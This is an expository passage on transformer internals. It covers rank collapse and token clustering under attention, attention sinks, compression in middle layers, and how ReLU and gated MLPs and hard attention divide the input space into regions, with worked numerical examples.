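Write the token vectors as the rows of a table $X$. If all rows are equal, the table has rank 1, so researchers call this tendency rank collapse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast it happens in a network that consists only of attention layers. They measure the residual, which is what remains of $X$ after subtracting the best-fitting common row $x$ from every token:

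$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top.$$

For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the theorem bounds a norm of the residual:

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_L)\rVert \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\lVert \mathrm{res}(X_0)\rVert^{3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4wH}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $w$ is a limit on the size of the weight matrices. This amounts to replacing the residual $r$ by $c\,r^3$ in each layer. With $c = 1$ and a starting residual of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. The exponent itself grows exponentially with depth, hence the term "doubly exponential". The bound shrinks only if $c\,r^2$ starts below 1, but in experiments Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range.

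The cube comes from the softmax. If all tokens lie within about $r$ of a common vector, the part of the scores that makes the attention weights differ between queries is of order $r^2$, because it multiplies a small deviation in the query by a small deviation in the key. All tokens then average the values with nearly the same weights. Their outputs differ by about $r^2$ times the spread of the values, which is itself of order $r$, so the difference is of order $r^3$.

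This argument applies only if every token attends to every other. When a language model's tokens are nearly equal, the attention weights approach those in the table above, and applying those weights once doesn't make the tokens equal. If the value matrices leave the vectors unchanged, the residual then shrinks by about half per layer, which is exponential but not doubly exponential.

### Skip connections, MLPs and normalisation

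Real transformers avoid this collapse mainly because each block adds its output to the residual stream (a skip connection) instead of replacing the stream. Dong and colleagues write the network's output as a sum over paths, where a path either passes through one head or skips the layer at each depth. There are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ heads, and the one path with $l=0$ carries the input through unchanged. They use this to prove a weak result, that for some choices of weights the residual never shrinks. One such choice sets all value matrices to zero, which switches attention off. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

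Skip connections preserve the differences between tokens, but the tokens can still come to point the same way. If two tokens start at (1,0) and (0,1) and each layer adds their average to both, they move to (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), then to (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The difference between them stays the same while their common part doubles each time, so the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.6 and then to 0.88. This alignment matters even though the distance between the tokens hasn't changed, because blocks receive only directions.

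Adding MLPs multiplies $c$ by the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch a distance, so the bound falls more slowly. This is only an upper bound, so MLPs could help preserve rank, but the bound doesn't prove that they do. Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, because rescaling can't raise the rank of a table. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Wu and colleagues in which normalisation can prevent the loss of rank.

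Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens. The residual, relative to the size of the output, quickly fell towards zero. Keeping the MLPs didn't prevent this, but without skip connections the MLPs receive inputs unlike any they saw in training. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, avoided that problem by training small image classifiers without skip connections. Accuracy on a ten-class task was 64% with two layers, 49% with eight, and 10% with twelve, the level expected from guessing. Skip connections also make deep networks easier to train, so collapse may not explain the whole drop.

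### Tokens as particles on a sphere

The rank theorem gives a speed limit but doesn't describe how tokens move. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat them as interacting particles. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, sets out the current state of this theory. Normalisation puts each token $x_i$ on a sphere of radius 1, depth becomes continuous time $t$, and the query, key and value matrices become the identity:

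$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}.$$

Here $\dot{x}_i$ is the velocity of token $i$, and $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the sum that points along $x_i$, so the token stays on the sphere. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention favours similar tokens. If queries and keys were simply normalised vectors with 128 entries, the standard attention formula would give $\beta = \sqrt{128} \approx 11$.

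Every token moves towards a weighted average of the others, so they attract one another. In three or more dimensions, for any $\beta \ge 0$ and almost every starting arrangement, all tokens end up at a single point. The proof uses an energy that rises as tokens come together,

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}.$$

The motion can stop at other arrangements, such as two opposite clusters, but these are unstable, and almost no starting point leads to them.

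The tokens can take extremely long to reach the single point. If they start in several well-separated groups, the tokens in each group merge within a time proportional to $\beta$. These clusters then barely move for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$, because the attention weights between tokens in different clusters are almost zero. At $\beta = 10$, a token's weight on another token at a right angle to it is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, of its weight on a token in its own cluster. Mathematicians call such long-lived states metastable. When such a state ends at large $\beta$, the two closest clusters merge first while the others barely move, and the energy rises in steps, staying nearly constant for long periods between merges.

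One case reduces to a single equation. If all pairs of tokens start with the same cosine $\rho$, they keep a common cosine, which changes as

$$\dot{\rho} = \frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $\rho = 0$ is a natural start. For $n = 100$ tokens the equation gives:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
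|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at $\rho = 0$ | 0.020 | 0.0081 | 0.00009 |
| Speed at $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Speed at $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Time from $\rho = 0$ to $\rho = 0.9$ | 3.4 | 5.5 | 237 |

Sharp attention delays the start enormously but hardly affects the end. If one unit of time stands for one layer, a 32-layer model with $\beta = 1$ would collapse in its first few layers, whereas with $\beta = 10$ the cosine would still be about 0.003 at the last layer. (The equation can't show intermediate clusters, because all pairs stay at the same angle.)

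How fast $1-\rho$ falls also depends on where the model normalises. The model above normalises after each step, and $1-\rho$ eventually falls like $e^{-2t}$. Llama normalises the input to each block but not the stream itself, which can grow. As a token's stream vector gets longer, each new block output turns it less, and Rigollet reports that $1-\rho$ then falls only like $1/t^2$. At $t = 32$, ignoring constant factors, $1-\rho$ would be about $10^{-28}$ in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

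Longer texts have the opposite effect, because more tokens flatten the attention weights. When all pairs of $n$ tokens are separated by the same angle, with cosine $\rho$, Rigollet gives a threshold at $\beta = \ln n/(1-\rho)$. As $n$ grows very large, a single layer makes all outputs point the same way if $\beta$ is below the threshold, while each token attends almost only to itself if $\beta$ is above it. With $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is about 17 for 4,096 tokens and 28 for a million. Some long-context models, including Qwen, multiply their attention scores by a factor that grows with $\ln n$.

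### Several heads, causal attention and many dimensions

Three papers from 2026 remove some of the simplifications. In *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Pendharkar (2026) studies several heads acting on the same tokens. Pendharkar proves that the total energy never falls if each head's score matrix is symmetric and equals its value matrix. The energy of a single head can still fall, even when the heads work in perpendicular subspaces, because all the heads move the same token on the same sphere. The theorem also replaces the softmax denominator with the number of tokens, so the weights no longer sum to one. Pendharkar shows that a natural energy of true softmax attention is not guaranteed to never fall. Rising energy also doesn't determine where the tokens end up, and it remains open whether every stable state with several heads is a single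 cluster.

For causal attention, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* that, under mild conditions, tokens settle into two opposite clusters at $\xi$ and $-\xi$, where $\xi$ is the direction that the value matrix stretches most. The result requires the largest eigenvalue (the stretching factor along $\xi$) to be positive, and is generally false otherwise. Two opposite clusters still lie on one line, so the token matrix has rank 1 even though many pairs of tokens have a cosine of −1, and the average cosine alone would not reveal this collapse.

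Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, find that many arrangements of separate clusters become stable when the dimension grows along with the number of tokens. Starting from random vectors, weak attention leads to collapse, attention of intermediate strength to one large cluster among many small ones, and strong attention to small clusters only. This doesn't contradict the single-point theorem, which applies to a fixed number of tokens in the limit of infinitely many layers. With 1,024 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, $\beta = 32$ in the notation above, and a cosine of at most 0.5 between clusters, the paper's scaling law predicts that small clusters last on the order of 30,000 layers. For a model with a hundred layers or fewer, the clusters that form along the way therefore matter more than the state the tokens would eventually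 reach.

A trained model also breaks other assumptions. Its weights usually change from layer to layer, so no single law of attraction applies throughout, and its value matrices can push tokens apart. None of these three models includes an MLP, which can enlarge a small difference between two vectors, though it can't separate identical ones.

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) der

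ives conditions on the weights of a transformer without normalisation or MLPs under which all tokens shrink to zero or diverge to infinity. Diverging tokens form a few groups, each with its own direction. Pham and colleagues also trained full language models with attention weights restricted to each case. Perplexity (prediction error) was 33.05 for the shrinking case, 32.07 for the diverging case and 32.37 without restrictions. This order fits the idea that convergence is harmful, but the highest perplexity is only 3% above the lowest.

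### Near-identical tokens in trained models

The clearest case of clustering comes from ALBERT, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the cosines between tokens at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48, and the values concentrate closer to 1 with depth. ALBERT XLarge normally has 24 layers, so the last two histograms come from a deeper network than the one its developers trained.

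Masumura and Taki found something similar with ordinary, unshared weights. They trained a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and an 86-million-parameter image transformer on small images, both with skip connections and MLPs. In every layer they plotted, the most common cosine between two tokens was 1.0. They distinguish this from full rank collapse because many tokens form groups with practically the same direction, but others remain different. The peak also doesn't show what share of token pairs have a cosine of 1.0.

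Masumura and Taki then let each layer reuse attention scores from earlier layers. The peak disappeared, and perplexity fell from 20.85 to 19.61. In a Llama-style model trained on the same text, perplexity fell much less, from 14.49 to 14.29. Reusing scores changes more than the angles between tokens, so these improvements are only indirect evidence that the near-identical tokens hurt performance.

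A cosine near 1 can also mislead when a few coordinates are very large. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, yet a later layer that reads only the second coordinate can tell them apart. The stream vectors of trained models do have such large coordinates, so high similarity doesn't by itself mean that information has been lost.

### Attention sinks

If averaging makes tokens alike, a head needs a way to avoid averaging when it has nothing useful to add. Its attention weights must sum to one, so trained models put the surplus weight on an attention sink, a token with little meaning that is usually the first. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. About 80% of that model's heads form strong sinks.

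A head that puts most of its weight on the sink changes the stream little, because the sink's value vector is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has a very long stream vector but unusually short keys and values. Its key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The short value vector gives the convex hull of the value vectors a corner near the origin. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest on vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.28.

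For example, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head acts like an if-else rule that does almost nothing by default.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that sinks exist to limit mixing. Its bound on how strongly one token can influence another multiplies the attention weights along each path through the layers. If 80% of the weight goes to the sink, each step between ordinary tokens has a weight of at most 0.2, so a path with three such steps contributes a factor of at most $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, per combination of heads. The paper also reports a test on Gemma 7B that changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on all the token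 vectors. The effect spread much further without the special token at the start of the text. This supports the argument, although removing that token also gives the model an input unlike its training data, which could disturb it in other ways.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that some models have sinks besides the first token. These sinks have different properties, and their effect on the generated text is unknown. Leaving the first token out of the attention count may therefore not remove all of the distortion.

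### Sinks and compressed middle layers

In many models the token vectors of a text look compressed in the middle layers, in the sense that a few directions hold nearly all of their squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace both this and the sinks to the first token's huge stream vector. Let $M$ be its squared length, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the table of tokens then satisfies

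$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

Suppose the first token has length 1,000 and the other 999 each have length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 99,900, so one direction holds at least 90.9% of the total even if the other tokens are all perpendicular to it.

Across six models and 7,500 mathematics problems, changes in the first token's length from layer to layer correlated at −0.9 with changes in the entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when few directions dominate. The correlation with the share of sink heads was weaker, at 0.58. Deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and reduced the share of sink heads from at least 85% to zero. In some other models, sinks persisted even when the entropy no longer fell, so sinks and low entropy don't always share a cause.

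Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases: broad mixing in roughly the first 20% of layers, compression with little mixing up to 85%, and refinement of individual tokens in the remaining layers. They connect the middle phase with the finding that simple classifiers work best on vectors from 25% to 75% of the depth. But their theorem is mostly about the first token. In the example, the other 999 tokens could fill hundreds of directions and the table would still count as compressed. The blocks also receive this table only after normalisation, when the first token accounts for about a thousandth of the total and the theorem no longer implies compression. Testing whether the ordinary tokens are compressed requires leaving out the first token or normalising before measuring.

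### What closeness reveals about computation

Attention sinks show fairly directly which heads are active. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a short value vector adds little to the token being updated. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of sinks in middle and late layers varies with the prompt, so we can use sinks to see where tokens exchange information and how this changes from text to text.

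The angles between tokens reveal little about what the model computes with the information in them. Two tokens can point almost the same way because averaging has erased what distinguished them, or because they share a large component that later layers ignore. Telling these cases apart requires testing whether later layers can still use the remaining difference. Much of that use happens in the MLPs, where a small difference between two inputs can switch a hidden unit on or off.

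## How an MLP divides its input space into regions

Each hidden unit of a plain ReLU MLP switches on or off at a hyperplane. For unit $k$, this is the set of normalised token vectors $n$ at which its pre-activation $z_k = w_k\cdot n + b_k$ is zero. The sign pattern, which records which units are on, identifies an input's region. Every region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

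Within a region each ReLU just multiplies its input by a fixed number, 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. With these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix $S$, the layer becomes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = W_2 S (W_1 n + b_1) + b_2 = A n + c, \qquad A = W_2 S W_1, \quad c = W_2 S b_1 + b_2.$$

$S$ is constant inside the region, so $A$ and $c$ are too, and the MLP is a piecewise affine map. Balestriero and colleagues call this the spline form and write it as a sum over all regions $\omega$, in which an indicator (1 if the input is in the region, 0 otherwise) selects the right term:

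$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = \sum_{\omega} (A_\omega n + c_\omega)\,1_{\{n\in\omega\}}.$$

### Two inputs and three units

Take an MLP with inputs $n_1$ and $n_2$ and three hidden units that compute $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_1+n_2-1$. Let the output be

$$f = \max(0,n_1) + \max(0,n_2) - 2\max(0,\,n_1+n_2-1).$$

The three boundaries are the two axes and a diagonal line, which together enclose a triangle. Three units have eight sign patterns, but only seven occur:

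| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | $0$ |
| on | off | off | $n_1$ |
| off | on | off | $n_2$ |
| on | on | off (the triangle) | $n_1+n_2$ |
| on | on | on | $2-n_1-n_2$ |
| on | off | on | $2-n_1-2n_2$ |
| off | on | on | $2-2n_1-n_2$ |
| off | off | on | impossible: two negative numbers can't add up to more than 1 |

In any ReLU layer, the formulas of neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary, because a unit's contribution is zero where it switches on. On the diagonal, for example, both $n_1+n_2$ and $2-n_1-n_2$ equal 1. Only the slope changes abruptly, because when an input crosses the boundary of unit $k$, the matrix $A$ gains or loses a rank-1 term, column $k$ of $W_2$ times row $k$ of $W_1$. Two inputs whose patterns differ in a single sign therefore go through almost the same calculation, while inputs that differ in thousands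 of signs may share little of it.

### Counting the regions

How many regions can $k$ hyperplanes make in $D$ dimensions? Adding one more hyperplane to $k-1$ others splits some of the existing regions in two. The number it splits equals the number of pieces into which the others cut the new hyperplane, which has only $D-1$ dimensions. So

$$R(k,D) = R(k-1,D) + R(k-1,D-1), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad R(k,D)=\sum_{j=0}^{D}\binom{k}{j}.$$

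The formula holds for hyperplanes in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more of them meet at any point than the space has dimensions. For three such lines in a plane, it gives $1+3+3=7$ regions. Any other arrangement of the same number of hyperplanes has fewer regions.

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, define a region slightly differently, as a maximal connected set on which the whole function is affine. If a unit has no effect on the output, its hyperplane separates two sign patterns but not two affine maps, so this definition can give fewer regions than counting sign patterns. They also analyze stacked ReLU layers. A second layer with three units can cut each of the seven regions into at most seven, for a maximum of 49.

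Current language models usually leave out the biases $b_k$, so every hyperplane passes through the origin. The number of regions is then smaller. To count them, take one of the hyperplanes and shift a copy of it off the origin. The other $k-1$ hyperplanes cut the copy into $R(k-1,D-1)$ pieces, and each region on that side contains exactly one piece. The same is true on the other side, so

$$R_0(k,D) = 2\sum_{j=0}^{D-1}\binom{k-1}{j}.$$

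For 50 units the two formulas give:

| | $D=1$ | $D=2$ | $D=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | 51 | 1,276 | 20,876 |
| Without biases | 2 | 100 | 2,452 |

Without biases, the regions are cones. If a vector lies in a region, so does every positive multiple of it, so only the vector's direction determines which region it is in.

The reduction disappears on a slice that misses the origin. In a plane, 50 lines through the origin make 100 regions, but they cut a line that misses the origin at up to 50 separate points, and so into 51 pieces, the same as for units with biases. In general, a flat slice of dimension $D$ that misses the origin has up to $R(k,D)$ regions. (A bias is itself a slice of this kind. A unit with a bias behaves like a unit without one that has an extra input fixed at 1.)

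In a transformer, the possible inputs to the MLP for a given text, before normalisation, are the old stream vector plus the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls. The flat space that contains them will usually miss the origin. For the second token in Llama-2-7B, this space has at most 32 dimensions. With 11,008 hidden units, $R(11008,32)$ is about $10^{94}$, so even for the second token, the bound on dimension does not limit the number of regions in practice. The possible inputs cover only part of the flat space, so they may reach far fewer regions.

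Cosentino and Shekkizhar plot the upper bound for 50, 100 and 500 units and describe its growth with the input dimension $D$ as exponential. That description is fair only while $D$ is well below half the number of units. With 50 units, going from one dimension to two multiplies the bound by 25, and going from two to three multiplies it by 16. Going from 25 dimensions to 50 less than doubles it, because the bound at 25 dimensions is already more than half of the $2^{50}$ possible sign patterns. For Llama-2's 11,008 units in 4,096 dimensions, one more dimension would multiply the bound by about 1.7.

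Counting regions is useful because a function with few affine pieces can't follow a curve closely. Cosentino and Shekkizhar fitted a sine wave with 50 and 500 hidden units, and the error was smaller where the network had more regions. But in 4,096 dimensions, the maximum number of regions for one Llama-2 layer exceeds $10^{3150}$, and the inputs from any collection of texts can fall in only a tiny fraction of these. The maximum therefore describes the architecture, and researchers have to measure how a trained model uses its regions.

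### The distance to the nearest boundary

The distance from an input to the hyperplane of unit $k$ is the size of the unit's signal divided by the length of its weight vector. The distance to the edge of the region is the smallest of these:

$$\mathrm{dist}(n,\partial\Omega) = \min_k \frac{|w_k\cdot n+b_k|}{\lVert w_k\rVert}.$$

In the example with three units, the point $(0.2, 0.3)$ is 0.2 from the boundary of the first unit, 0.3 from that of the second, and $0.5/\sqrt2\approx0.35$ from the diagonal boundary of the third. The nearest boundary is 0.2 away, so no smaller change to the input can switch any unit.

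In a large layer, the distance to the nearest hyperplane is tiny by chance alone. If the weight vectors pointed in random directions, the distances from a normalised vector of length 64 in 4,096 dimensions to the hyperplanes would be the absolute values of standard normal variables, typically a little below 1. The smallest of 11,008 such distances would be about 0.0001. The rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic can be that large, so the signs of the closest few units may depend on the hardware. A small distance therefore doesn't show by itself that a token lies at an important border. A useful comparison is with the distances for other tokens or for random weights.

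The formula also measures straight-line distance in the space of MLP inputs. Normalised vectors lie on an ellipsoid, but the nearest point on the hyperplane is usually off it, so a token would have to move slightly further along the ellipsoid to reach the boundary.

### Smooth units as soft switches

Balestriero and colleagues describe the spline form as exact for current language models, even though these use smooth functions such as SiLU instead of ReLU. They rely on an earlier argument from Balestriero and Baraniuk's *From Hard to Soft* (2018).

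A ReLU unit chooses between two affine functions of its input, 0 and $z$, and outputs the larger. Balestriero and Baraniuk recast this choice as a guess. They assume that the input came from one of two Gaussian clouds, one for each state of the unit. ReLU picks the more probable state and applies its function. A soft version instead averages the two functions, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The probability of the "on" state works out as $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the average is

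$$\sigma(z)\cdot z + (1-\sigma(z))\cdot 0 = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is SiLU. (The paper uses the name "sigmoid gated linear unit". This function has a single signal that gates itself, unlike SwiGLU, which multiplies two different signals.)

A parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 connects the soft and hard versions. The weights of the two states maximise $\beta$ times the average score plus $1-\beta$ times the entropy of the weights, which rewards spreading them evenly. The resulting function is $z\,\sigma(\eta z)$ with $\eta=\beta/(1-\beta)$:

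| $\beta$ | Function | Output at $z=-1$ | Output at $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $z/2$ (linear) | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | SiLU | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | nearly ReLU | −0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 1 (limit) | ReLU | 0 | 1 |

This is a good explanation of where SiLU's shape could come from, but it doesn't make the spline form exact. The weights in the average change with the input, so the result isn't affine in either state. SiLU's slope rises from 0.5 at $z=0$ to about 1.1 near $z=2.4$ and then falls back towards 1, whereas it would be constant for all positive $z$ if SiLU were affine there.

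The spline form is instead an approximation whose accuracy depends on the size of the signals. SiLU differs from ReLU by 0.27 at $z=\pm1$, by 0.03 at $\pm5$ and by 0.0005 at $\pm10$. A layer therefore behaves much like a ReLU layer only when most of its signals are far from zero.

### Gated units are quadratic

The MLPs of most current models depart further from the spline form, and replacing SiLU with ReLU wouldn't remove this difference. Write $\gamma_k$ and $u_k$ for row $k$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $y_k$ for column $k$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. With a hard ReLU gate, the units whose gates are off drop out, and the layer computes

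$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = \sum_{k\ \text{on}} y_k\,(\gamma_k\cdot n)(u_k\cdot n).$$

Each term multiplies two linear functions of the same input, so the output is quadratic inside a region. For example, a unit with gate signal $n_1$ and second signal $n_2$ outputs $n_1n_2$ wherever $n_1$ is positive. It outputs 1 at $(1,1)$ and 9 at $(3,3)$. Halfway between them, at $(2,2)$, it outputs 4, whereas an affine map would output 5. Doubling an input quadruples the layer's output, but it would only double the output of a plain ReLU layer without biases.

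*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) makes the same observation and argues that it helps explain why gated MLPs perform better, which Shazeer could not explain. Suppose an MLP has one input and its boundaries lie a distance $h$ apart. Straight pieces can match the height and average slope of a smooth curve but not its bend, which leaves an error proportional to $h^2$. Parabolas can match the bend too, so their error is proportional to $h^3$. With $P$ parameters, the error should therefore fall like $1/P^2$ for a plain MLP and $1/P^3$ for a gated one. Queiruga fitted MLPs with up to 50 hidden units to a smooth function and measured exponents of −2.18 for the plain MLP and −3.12 for the gated one.

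The advantage shrank on harder problems. On a synthetic task with five inputs, the exponents were −0.55 and −1.00, and on a dataset of Californian house prices, both were −0.09. Queiruga notes that the effect may not dominate in large models, where the functions to be learned may not be smooth. But the result shows that region counts aren't comparable between the two types of MLP, because one quadratic piece can replace several affine ones.

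The code that Balestriero and colleagues published for Llama-2 computes both the sign patterns and the distance to the nearest boundary from the gate signals alone. This gives the right partition for a hard gate, because a unit's formula changes only where its gate switches. When the second signal crosses zero, the unit's output changes sign but its formula stays the same.

The gate signs nevertheless give less information about the output than the signs in a plain ReLU layer. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated unit with a strongly positive gate can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on the sign of the second signal. Two tokens in the same region can therefore receive opposite contributions from every active unit. Recording the sign of the second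 signal too would distinguish them, but which sign counts as positive is arbitrary, because negating both $u_k$ and $y_k$ leaves the unit's behaviour unchanged.

A SwiGLU unit can also be active when its gate signal is negative. If the gate signal is −1 and the second signal is 4, the unit's activation is about −1.1. Gerstner and Schütze studied the weights of 12 language models and found units for which these weakly negative gates clearly matter, although researchers often treat SiLU and GELU as if they were ReLU. Close to the boundary, where the gate signal $z$ is near zero, SiLU is approximately $z/2$ on both sides, so a unit's behaviour hardly changes when the signal changes sign, and the sign is informative mainly when the signal is far from zero.

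There is still an exact way to write a SwiGLU layer as a matrix times its input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = A(n)\,n, \qquad A(n) = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,n)\big)\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

But this matrix changes with every change in the gate signals, whereas the spline form needs one matrix for a whole region.

### What normalisation changes

These formulas take the normalised vector as input, but the regions can also be described in terms of the stream vector $x$ before normalisation. The division in RMSNorm can't change a sign, so for a unit without a bias, the sign of its signal is the sign of $(g\odot w_k)\cdot x$. The boundaries are still hyperplanes through the origin in the space of stream vectors, and two tokens share a region before normalisation exactly when they share one after it. Balestriero and colleagues prove that normalisation changes neither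 the number of regions nor which region an input belongs to.

The invariance doesn't extend to distances, because multiplying $x$ by ten makes its distance to every boundary ten times larger but leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The invariance also fails for units with biases. Their boundaries satisfy $\sqrt d\,(g\odot w_k)\cdot x + b_k\lVert x\rVert = 0$, which describes a curved surface unless $b_k$ is zero.

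Dividing by $\lVert x\rVert$ makes the output a non-affine function of $x$ inside a region, even for a plain ReLU layer without biases. In two dimensions, with all factors in $g$ equal to 1, take a unit that outputs the first normalised coordinate, $\sqrt2\,x_1/\lVert x\rVert$. It gives 1.41 at $(1,0)$ and 0.14 at $(1,10)$. Halfway between these points, an affine map would give 0.78, but the unit gives 0.28. So for Llama-2 we can map the gate regions back to the residual stream exactly, but we can't map back a single linear rule for each region.

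### Attention as a partition

Attention has no on-off units, but it does divide up a space if each head attends only to the token with the highest score. Su and Liu study this limit of hard attention. They fix the keys $k_1,\dots,k_N$ of the visible tokens and let the query $q$ vary. Token $j$ wins when $q\cdot k_j$ is at least as large as the score of any other token. Since

$$\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2 - \lVert k_j\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k_j,$$

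the winner is the token with the smallest value of the left-hand side. This is the definition of a power diagram, a partition in which each query belongs to the nearest key after subtracting a key-specific bonus from the squared distance. Here the bonus is the squared length of the key. If all keys are equally long, the bonuses cancel and each query goes to the nearest key.

The earlier example of three tokens with one-dimensional keys 0, 1 and 2 shows the difference. A query of 1.2 is nearest to the key 1, but its scores are 0, 1.2 and 2.4, so the third token scores highest. The third token scores highest for every positive query, and the first for every negative one. The second token's cell contains only the query 0, where all three tokens tie. A head with $N$ visible tokens therefore has at most $N$ cells, and often fewer.

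When attention selects only the highest-scoring token, its geometry differs from that of a ReLU MLP in two ways. First, a ReLU hyperplane cuts through the entire space, but the hyperplane where two tokens have equal scores is a boundary only where those scores are the highest. With five tokens, the full hyperplanes would separate up to 120 score orderings, although there are at most five regions, one for each token that can score highest. Second, the output is constant within each region and equals the highest-scoring token's value vector, whereas an MLP's output can vary as an affine function of its input.

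With several heads, the regions come from overlaying the diagrams of all heads in the space of token vectors. Each region corresponds to a combination of winners, one per head, so $H$ heads have at most $N^H$ regions. Su and Liu show that a Minkowski sum describes the overlay. The sum is of polytopes made from the keys, not of the value hulls that contain the layer's output. They compare attention layers with 512 dimensions, 512 tokens and the same total number of parameters. A layer with one large head has at most 512 regions, while a layer with eight heads has at most $512^8$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, although real weights may produce far fewer.

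The dimension of the space limits this growth. In a plane, each head's cells are sectors around the origin, separated by at most $N$ rays. Three heads with ten tokens each produce at most 30 rays in total, and so at most 30 regions, not 1,000. With at least $d$ heads in $d$ dimensions, the number of regions grows no faster than $(HN)^{d-1}$. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads and 4,096 dimensions, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

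Stacking $L$ layers raises the maximum number of regions to the order of $N^{HL}$ when there are fewer heads than dimensions. Su and Liu prove that some choice of weights attains this growth rate. Their model has hard attention, ReLU MLPs and no normalisation, and only one token's vector varies while the keys stay fixed. In a real transformer, changing the text changes both queries and keys, so the boundaries are generally quadratic instead of flat.

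Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, reach a similar conclusion by construction. An attention head whose scores equal its values outputs the largest value under hard attention, and comes close to it under a sharp softmax. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the softmax-weighted average is 2.58, and it rises to 2.99 when the scores are multiplied by 5. They use such heads to build transformers that approximate maxout networks as closely as desired, with a number of affine regions that grows exponentially with depth. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't establish whether training finds them.

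### Ordinary softmax attention

Some of this still holds at the softmax's ordinary temperature. A higher score always means a higher weight, so the token with the largest weight is the same as under hard attention. The cells and the ties between them are therefore the same at every temperature.

The output, however, is no longer constant inside a cell. The earlier bound on the distance to a corner of the hull implies that the output stays near the winner's value vector only if the winner's score is well ahead. The output's distance from that vector can never exceed the largest distance between two value vectors, so the bound is informative only when it falls below this limit. If the winner leads 4,095 other tokens by the same margin, that margin must exceed $\ln 4095\approx8.3$. Su and Liu show that the output's sensitivity to the query also shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

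Near a boundary, the partition may be only weakly related to the output. If ten tokens have almost equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.1, and a change in which token scores highest hardly changes the average. In a head with a strong attention sink, most queries lie in the sink's cell, so the partition barely distinguishes them, even if their remaining attention weight goes to different tokens.

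### Expert routing

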